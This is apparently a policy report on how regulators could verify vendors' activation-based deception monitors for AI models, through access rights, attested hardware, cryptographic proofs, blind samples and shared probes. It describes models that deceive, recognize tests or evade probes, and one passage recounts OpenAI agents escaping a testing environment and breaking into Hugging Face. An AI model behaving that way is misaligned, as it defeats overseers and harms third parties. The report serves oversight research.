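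These results suggest that a regulator negotiating with vendors should ask for access to one well-chosen layer of every model rather than all the layers of a few. The regulator should put its remaining effort into collecting examples of many kinds of lies, since more transcripts of one kind can make a probe worse at detecting the others.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Two proposed scales have confusingly similar names. Access levels (ALs) describe what access a vendor gives evaluators, while AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

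*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level also covers information about the model and time to study it, which is at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2 and longer at AL3.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, replies and chain of thought, including versions with fewer safeguards | Minor updates and low-risk models |
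| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the responses of safety filters | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients, and fine-tuning with a custom objective | Major jumps, or when a release depends on the results |

Full access to activations belongs to AL3, but it is unclear which level covers partial access. In their overview, Charnock and colleagues count observing activations as grey-box access, which they assign to AL2, but their detailed list for AL2 omits it. A 2026 report for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, puts selected activations in AL2 (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*).

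Charnock and colleagues describe AL3 as experimental, and wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. A vendor could therefore reject a request for activations as too ambitious, even though a rotated probe needs only one layer's activations on 600 ordinary sentences. A regulator should name the layer and texts it wants instead of asking for an access level.

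The assurance levels come from Brundage and colleagues, who stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Rough cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs, chain of thought and scores for possible next tokens | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internals, safety documents and staff interviews | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
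| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models, training data and relevant internal messages | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Adds hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The readiness dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assumed that large investments would begin soon after January 2026.

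A one-off test with a probe could be part of an AAL-2 audit, in which auditors use the model's internals to look for behaviour such as deliberate underperformance. A live monitor under outside control fits better in AAL-3, which includes continuous automated monitoring of model behaviour. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, so their immediate recommendations do not include such a monitor.

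A regulator could still run one probe continuously without the rest of AAL-3. But the probe's readings would not justify AAL-3's level of confidence, which also depends on access to training records, staff and decisions.

### European powers to inspect a model

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission broad powers to inspect a general-purpose model during an evaluation. The Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether the vendor is complying with the Act, if the information it has gathered is insufficient. It may also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets software send requests to the model) or other technical means, and a vendor that refuses can face a fine.

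*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted on 20 July 2026, allows requests for source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and "access to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation does not name activations, but on any natural reading they are part of a running model's state. Modifying that state could include steering, which Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to be able to do.

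The Commission can request every level of access that the vendor's employees have, or more. It can also set minimum speeds, so a vendor can't frustrate an audit with a very slow connection. It can order the vendor to turn off logging that would track the evaluation, which would help keep test conversations secret. The access must suit the evaluation's objectives.

The regulation also requires experts to protect confidential information and maintain suitable security. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any ownership or staff they share with AI vendors, and any contracts with those vendors over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission would exclude some experienced evaluators if it applied this requirement strictly, because many work under contract for the companies whose models they test.

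The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives vendors a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code covers the most advanced models. Appendix 3.4 commits vendors to giving evaluation teams adequate access, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations", gradients and chains of thought, along with enough time, computing power and engineering support. It gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to independent outside evaluators. A vendor can skip outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searches early and finds no qualified ones.

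The words "as appropriate" give vendors considerable discretion. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as accepting standards that range from current best practice to more innovative methods, and think AL1 is the minimum. On that reading, a vendor could follow the Code without giving outsiders any activations. But the Code requires vendors to tell the AI Office what access evaluators received, so the Commission can see whether competitors gave more.

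### An evaluation or a standing monitor

The European Commission's powers clearly cover audit tests. During an evaluation, the Commission could run anchor texts through a vendor's model, apply a shared probe, build a new probe or test the vendor's own monitor. These powers provide a much weaker basis for a standing monitor on user traffic.

A request under Article 92 has to state its purpose and reasons, which would be difficult for permanent monitoring that wasn't prompted by a particular concern. The regulation's access rules also refer to the model and its infrastructure, not to users' conversations. Neither Article 92 nor the access rules limit how long an evaluation can last, so the Commission could perhaps justify a few weeks of live measurement while investigating a specific risk. But a deception monitor that ran indefinitely on every vendor's traffic would need a clearer legal basis.

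Measure 3.5 of the Code, which covers models already on the market, comes closer to continuous monitoring. Vendors should give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought. The measure doesn't mention giving them activations. Its examples of what vendors themselves might do include logging inputs and outputs in a way that preserves privacy, and monitoring model features that outsiders can't see, such as hidden chains of thought.

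A vendor could reasonably count its own activation monitor as an example of this. The simplest way to get comparable live readings in Europe may therefore be to add activation monitors to the Code's examples, along with a common test and a standard way to report alarms. The vendor would run the monitor, and the Commission could use its evaluation powers to check it periodically.

Either arrangement would need staff. The Code's chairs urged the Commission in 2025 to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, even though the unit had not been asked to compare activation monitors.

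### American law and the Hugging Face investigation

American law relies more on what developers disclose. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar but sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. Neither law gives outside auditors a right to access a model's activations, so an American regulator would need vendors' cooperation or new legislation.

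The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, is one of the bills that would require audits of frontier AI companies. Such audits would make activation monitoring possible only if the rules also gave auditors access to activations, because many kinds of audit need only prompts and replies.

Outside investigators can receive little access in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers, who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published their report. The researchers could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

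The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved, so they had less access to it than AL1 provides. To test whether a probe would have caught the agents, someone would have had to run the agents' transcripts through the model again and record its activations. Six days is far less than the 20 business days that the European Code suggests for most evaluations. Evaluations before a release may allow more time than this investigation, which followed an emergency, but they can be rushed too. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

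The break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53 because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A regulator that waited for such reports before asking to see a model's internals would have missed the break-in, which was one of the clearest reasons to ask.

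### Vendors' objections

**Trade secrets.** A vendor may keep its model's width secret, but anyone who sees one complete activation can learn the width by counting its entries. The anchored method can avoid this if the vendor computes the angles itself and sends only those. A rotation normally requires the anchors' activations, which would disclose the width. The rotation was more accurate in Alpman and Altun's comparison, so a regulator may have to choose between accuracy and secrecy unless the calculation is done somewhere that neither side can inspect.

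**Weight theft.** Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients can help someone reverse-engineer a model and, in extreme cases, recover some of its weights. Hurel and colleagues, who consulted 39 experts, rated permission to read a model's internals as carrying a high risk of theft and accidental exposure, and permission to change them as riskier still. Google supported their project, and they describe the ratings as indicative.

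The rating for reading internals covers activations, weights and architecture together, so it probably overstates the risk of sharing a few activations. One activation from a single layer for each of 600 sentences takes up about 5 MB in total, if each activation has 4,096 numbers stored at two bytes each. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB in the same format, over 3,000 times as much. A strict limit on how much data can leave the system could therefore let the activations through but stop anyone from copying the weights.

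**User privacy.** A live monitor processes private conversations, and activation oracles can sometimes reconstruct nearby text from an activation. Sending a regulator activations from user traffic could therefore expose what users wrote. The vendor can reduce this risk by running the monitor itself and sending the regulator only alarm counts.

Differential privacy can protect the counts further by adding random noise that makes it hard to tell whether any one conversation was included. In its most common form, the noise in a count has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε at 0.1, this is about 14. That hardly matters for a count of 1,000 alarms, but it would make a count of 10 confirmed cases useless. For rare behaviours, reviewers bound by confidentiality would have to examine the conversations instead.

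**Engineering cost.** Running a simple probe takes little computing power. Most of the cost is the staff vendors need to set up secure access, help evaluators and protect confidential material. Charnock and colleagues add that a long evaluation can delay a release, and that the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply. They suggest a dedicated contact person at each vendor and common access standards, so that access doesn't have to be negotiated anew for each evaluation. A standard interface that returns one layer's activations for a given text would also spread the engineering cost over many audits.

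### Secure rooms, on-premises evaluators and confidential computing

Brundage and colleagues point to a precedent in company mergers, where a buyer's advisers may study confidential information in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space. AI auditors could work in a similar room on the vendor's devices and take out only approved results.

Evaluators on the vendor's premises can have deep access without the model being copied off-site. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site work but considered it unfeasible as a general system at the time, because no international authority existed to organize it and governments might fear espionage by foreign inspectors. Voluntary arrangements have since gone ahead, including METR's visit to OpenAI and a partnership on embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced with the consulting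 firm Accenture in September 2026. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger group of outside auditors with less access but more independence. For comparisons between vendors, the regulator should also ensure the same terms at each company.

Confidential computing would reduce the need for either side to trust the other with its secrets. It uses a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that the machine's owner can't look inside. For a shared monitor, the process could be:

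1. The vendor loads its model into the enclave.
2. The regulator loads the test conversations and the probe.
3. The enclave runs the model, applies the probe and releases only the agreed scores.

The vendor wouldn't see the conversations or the probe's weights, and the regulator wouldn't see the activations or the model's weights. This arrangement would also let the regulator use a rotation without learning the model's width.

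Secure enclaves have had only small trials. In early 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered them the most promising way to protect the data each side supplies, but did not know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have taken part in tests of software for joint evaluations in enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data while it stays encrypted, is much further from being practical for large language models.

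Security measures can also conflict with the secrecy of the test. Hurel and colleagues recommend that vendors and evaluators log and review sessions, and that vendors check queries for suspicious patterns. Those logs could reveal the regulator's test conversations, so the European Commission can order a vendor to turn off some logging. As a compromise, an independent body could keep encrypted logs and open them only if someone suspects theft or misuse. The vendor could still limit how much data leaves the room, since that doesn't require reading the conversations.

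## Whether auditors can trust the readings a vendor supplies

Most monitoring will run on the vendor's own servers, and the auditor will receive a file of activations or a list of scores. Even a well-calibrated reading can then mislead. It may come from a different model than the one customers use, or from the right model processing a different text. It may also be genuine but unrepresentative, because the vendor has tuned its model or monitor to the test.

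The model a vendor runs can differ from the one an auditor tested without any dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison of companies that host the open model Kimi K2, in which some scored only 61% to 72% for how closely the model's tool calls matched those of a reference version. It also mentions a bug at Anthropic that degraded replies for weeks before anyone noticed. An auditor who had tested a clean copy of either model would have missed these faults. Goyal and colleagues found that substituted responses could not be detected from a small classifier's predictions, so outputs alone may not reveal a swap either.

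### Hashes and attested hardware

The easiest check is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing a single weight produces a different one. The vendor signs and publishes the hash of the model it deploys, and the auditor computes the hash of the model under test and compares the two. Publishing the hash reveals nothing useful about the weights. The hash should also cover everything else that can change a reading, including the number format, any hidden system prompt, and the monitor's weights and threshold.

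A hash only identifies a file, and the vendor's servers may be running a different one. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating it is supposed to detect.

Attested hardware, which builds on the secure enclaves that can protect confidential evaluations, provides evidence about what a server is running. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes the process:

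1. The vendor publishes its serving code and a fingerprint of the finished program.
2. The chip signs a certificate that identifies the code it is running.
3. The auditor compares the certificate with the published fingerprint.
4. Public logs keep the certificates, so the auditor can check later what ran on a given day.

If the certified code hashes the weights as it loads them and also runs the monitor, the certificate can cover every step from the model to the score.

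*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) puts the overhead at about 20% on Nvidia's H100 chips. Some smaller providers already sell attested services to protect users' privacy, and according to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing one. But the auditor has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and Google's and Amazon's own AI chips do not offer the same feature. A vendor with mixed hardware might attest only some of its servers, so a regulator should ask what share of user traffic the attested servers handle.

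### Re-running a sample on the auditor's copy

An auditor with a copy of the model can run some of the same texts and compare activations. Sending complete activations would take a lot of data, so Karvonen and colleagues compress them. Both sides use a shared random seed to generate the same projection P, which turns thousands of numbers into a fingerprint of, for example, eight. The auditor then computes the distance

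d = ‖Pa − Pâ‖

where a is the vendor's activation and â is the auditor's. Honest runs don't give a distance of exactly zero, because batch size, number format and hardware all affect rounding. The auditor therefore has to measure how far apart honest runs are on trusted machines, and set the tolerance just above that.

Suppose readings from honest runs on one type of GPU differ by at most 0.05, and readings from a model compressed to save money differ from the original's by 0.08. A tolerance of 0.05 catches the compressed model. If the vendor also uses an older GPU on which honest readings differ by up to 0.10, the tolerance has to rise to 0.10 to accept them, and the compressed model passes too.

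In the experiments, fingerprints from just two tokens identified models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits, with an AUROC above 0.999. Smaller changes were harder to detect on mixed hardware. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one honest software set-up differed from the reference about as much as one that deliberately stored the model's context at lower precision. The researchers excluded the honest set-up from their main results, but a regulator would have to decide whether it counts as the same model.

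The tolerance also limits how precisely an auditor can confirm a monitor's verdicts. If h and ĥ are the vendor's and the auditor's full activations, a probe's two scores can differ by at most

|w·h − w·ĥ| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h − ĥ‖

If the weights have length 2 and the activations agree to within 0.05, the scores can differ by up to 0.1. The auditor can't confirm an alarm whose score is less than 0.1 from the threshold, so a protocol should require reporting how many verdicts are that close.

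Matching activations show that the model could have processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. That is enough when the auditor supplies the transcripts. But if the test depends on the model's own replies, a vendor could submit harmless text from elsewhere, and its activations would still match. Karvonen and colleagues' second check deals with this by having both sides use the same random seed to choose tokens. More than 98% of tokens then match in honest runs, and 300 tokens are enough to detect 4-bit compression.

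Re-running a reply through the model takes little compute because a model can process finished text three to five times as fast as it can generate it. Checking 1% of replies would add roughly 0.2% to 0.3% to the compute needed to generate them.

### How many readings to check

If a share q of readings is false and each check of a false reading catches it with probability c, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is

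1 − (1 − qc)ⁿ

Guo and colleagues assume that a cheating vendor misbehaves on at least 10% of requests, since swapping in a cheaper model less often would save little money. At that 10% rate, even if a check has only a 1% chance of detecting misbehavior when it occurs, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the vendor.

To hide deception, a vendor would need to falsify far fewer readings. In the earlier example, 1,000 of a million conversations were deceptive, so the vendor could hide them all by falsifying 0.1% of its readings. Even if a check always detected a false reading, the auditor would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching one. If a check detected a false reading only 1% of the time, the auditor would need about 300,000.

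An auditor usually can't get a copy of a closed model, so Guo and colleagues have the vendor do the re-run inside an attested processor. The vendor publishes a hash of its model in advance. With each reply, it also returns a commitment, which is a sealed record of the scores the model used to choose its tokens. The vendor can't change this record later. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, reveals its identity after receiving the reply, and asks for proof that the scores are close to those of the model whose hash was published.

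The measure of closeness is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. The table shows how often the distance between Llama-3-70B's probabilities and those of a high-precision reference exceeded 0.1.

| What the vendor ran | Share of distances above 0.1 |
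|---|---|
| The promised model | 0.017% |
| The same model in a coarser 8-bit format | 1.7% |
| A model with 8 billion parameters | 11% |

Keeping the records reduced the servers' throughput by 0.3% to 1.0%. Each audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as normal, which is practical for a few thousand requests. The commitments cover token choices, but a vendor could commit to its monitor's score in the same way, before knowing which conversations came from the auditor.

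### Cryptographic proofs of inference

With a cryptographic proof, the auditor doesn't need to trust a chip maker or have a copy of the model. The vendor commits to its weights, then produces a file showing that running those weights on a particular prompt gives a particular reply. Anyone can check the file without repeating the computation.

Two systems published in November 2026, FlashProve and Sable, show the current overhead. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced FlashProve, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports its main figures. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the second system.

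| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Overhead | About 72 times normal serving per GPU, or 94 times at the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times computing the same tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 134.8 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
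| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

FlashProve's overhead is measured against a standard serving engine, while Sable's is measured against its own engine for the version of the model that it proves. Solberg warns that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models for now.

Proofs require exact arithmetic, so both systems convert the model to an integer version. On Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. A vendor would have to serve the integer version to customers, or the proof would describe a slightly different model from the one customers use. The published proofs cover the model's tokens but not a monitor's score. Adding a probe should take little extra computation, since it is only one more weighted sum, but the laboratory would have to set the threshold again on the integer version.

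At Sable's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, proving 1,000 audit conversations would cost about $64. Proving them on a frontier model would cost more, but probably not too much for an annual audit. But proving a request costs 72 times as much as running it normally, so proving 1% of live requests would add 72% to a vendor's GPU bill, while proving one in 10,000 would add about 0.7%.

Methods that need less computation give weaker guarantees. Song would let vendors keep their normal arithmetic and prove only random samples of it, each to within a rounding tolerance. At the default setting, a vendor could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering the share a vendor could skip to 10% takes about 6.6 times as much proving work.

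*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that suits activation monitors better, because the vendor commits to every activation in a run and then reveals only the ones the auditor picks. The paper reports that the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds on Llama-2-7B, compared with 388 seconds for a full proof with an earlier system, zkLLM. Each time it reveals activations, the vendor also reveals some of the model's weights, and the method assumes that different models' activations are easy to tell apart.

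For now, a regulator could require hashes from every vendor, re-run a random sample in a secure room, and use full proofs only for disputed readings. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that audits able to rule out serious deception by the company were not yet feasible. These tools cover only one part of such an audit.

### Volkswagen and the limits of verification

A vendor could pass every check described so far by tuning its model to the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of doing something similar with its diesel cars, by installing software that recognized official emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and the air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen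 said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

A hash would not have exposed this, because the cars tested in the laboratory ran the same software as the ones customers drove. Researchers at West Virginia University found the evidence by putting portable instruments in cars and measuring emissions on ordinary roads. The European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017.

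An AI model can learn to recognize a test without its vendor intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. A vendor can also accidentally tune its monitor to the test, for instance by keeping whichever version scores best on each year's published items. Probes can lose accuracy when someone deliberately tries to defeat them, so a good result on ordinary cases does not show how a monitor would perform under those conditions.

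### Rules for proficiency samples

Medical laboratories face a similar temptation. A laboratory that knows which blood sample will decide its grade could give it to the best technician, measure it five times and report the average. If single measurements have a coefficient of variation of 4%, the average of five has a coefficient of about 1.8% (4/√5). The laboratory would look more than twice as precise as it is for patients.

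US federal rules require laboratories to test proficiency samples along with their regular workload, using their usual staff and methods, and to measure each sample only as many times as they would a patient's. Laboratories may not discuss their results with one another before the deadline or send the samples elsewhere for testing. A laboratory that deliberately sends samples elsewhere can lose its certificate for at least a year.

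A monitoring standard could adopt these rules almost unchanged. The vendor would have to use the same monitor, threshold and human reviewers for test conversations as for all others, and could score a test conversation repeatedly only if it did so for every conversation.

The medical rules depend partly on honesty, because the samples usually arrive in packages that identify them as tests. A regulator can disguise its tests better with AI, since a prompt sent from an ordinary account can look like a customer's.

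### Blind samples and checks on live traffic

Blind samples have to resemble real use in more than their wording. An account that sends 400 unrelated questions about hazardous chemicals in one night will stand out, so the auditor should spread them over many accounts and weeks and mix them with harmless requests. The vendor should learn which conversations were tests only after it has committed to their scores.

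The auditor can then compare blind results with those from an announced test that uses similar items. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of 400 cases in the announced test and 70% of 400 blind ones. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.9 × 0.1/400 + 0.7 × 0.3/400) ≈ 0.027

or 2.7 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap of 20 points. Special handling is one possible cause, though the auditor would also have to check that the two sets were equally hard. Unannounced dates serve a similar purpose, because a vendor can't prepare a better monitor for one week if it doesn't know which week matters.

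Using new test items in every round makes it harder to tune a monitor to the test. Repeating a few old items also helps the auditor detect tuning, because a monitor that does much better on those than on equally difficult new items has probably been tuned to the test.

Blind samples can hide a test from the vendor, but the model may still detect that a scenario is artificial. The nearest equivalent to the road tests is therefore to check the monitor on real conversations. Reviewers bound by confidentiality could label a random sample, including conversations the monitor did not flag, and compare their labels with the monitor's results. This works for common behaviours, but a random sample would probably contain no cases of a very rare one, so the regulator would still need planted cases.

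### Whether to publish a common monitor

A regulator that runs one monitor on every vendor's model must decide whether to publish it. Publication lets other laboratories repeat the measurements and find mistakes, such as when Li and colleagues read the judge's scores in reverse. It also lets a vendor challenge a damaging result. Anthropic published FlashProve's code and formal proofs, but Pogorelec notes that the company does not promise that the paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code match. Outsiders can look for differences only because all three are public.

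Auditors can trust a monitor's readings more if the vendor doesn't know the monitor's weights. A vendor that knows them can choose between versions of a model partly by how well each one scores. The score may then improve without any change in how often the model deceives people.

A shared monitor also creates a single point of failure. The standard probe on Liars' Bench usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than false denials of hazardous knowledge. If every vendor relied on that probe, none of them would reliably detect these denials, and their low alarm rates would seem to confirm one another. Anyone who evaded the monitor at one vendor could try the same method at the others.

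A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, keep the test items sealed and run several different monitors. Outsiders could examine how the regulator builds and scores its monitors, but vendors wouldn't know the items in advance. The regulator could publish a hash of the sealed items before each round to show later that it hadn't changed them to suit a result. After the round, it could release the items so that others could check the labels.

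Using several monitors helps only if they miss different cases. Suppose three monitors each have a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows the results if their errors are independent and if their errors are identical.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Recall, independent errors | False alarms, independent errors | Recall, identical errors | False alarms, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
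| Any one monitor fires | 99.2% | 2.97% | 80% | 1% |
| At least two fire | 89.6% | 0.03% | 80% | 1% |

Real monitors will fall somewhere in between. The layer-20 and layer-40 probes for Liars' Bench did badly on different kinds of lies, which suggests even similar probes may partly complement each other. Probes trained on the same examples may share more errors than a probe and a text monitor.

The main weakness of the compromise is that a public method lets a vendor write its own items in the same style and tune its monitor on them. The regulator should welcome this tuning if it makes the monitor better at detecting lies in general. If it helps only with items in that style, blind samples and reviews of real traffic should show that the monitor does worse on other material.

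The monitors are also hard to keep secret, since a vendor must receive a rotated probe and its weights to run it on its own servers. The regulator could publish most of its monitors and keep one in reserve, running it only inside an enclave. If the reserve monitor's readings start to differ from those of the published monitors on a single vendor's model, the regulator would have reason to investigate that vendor and replace the published set.
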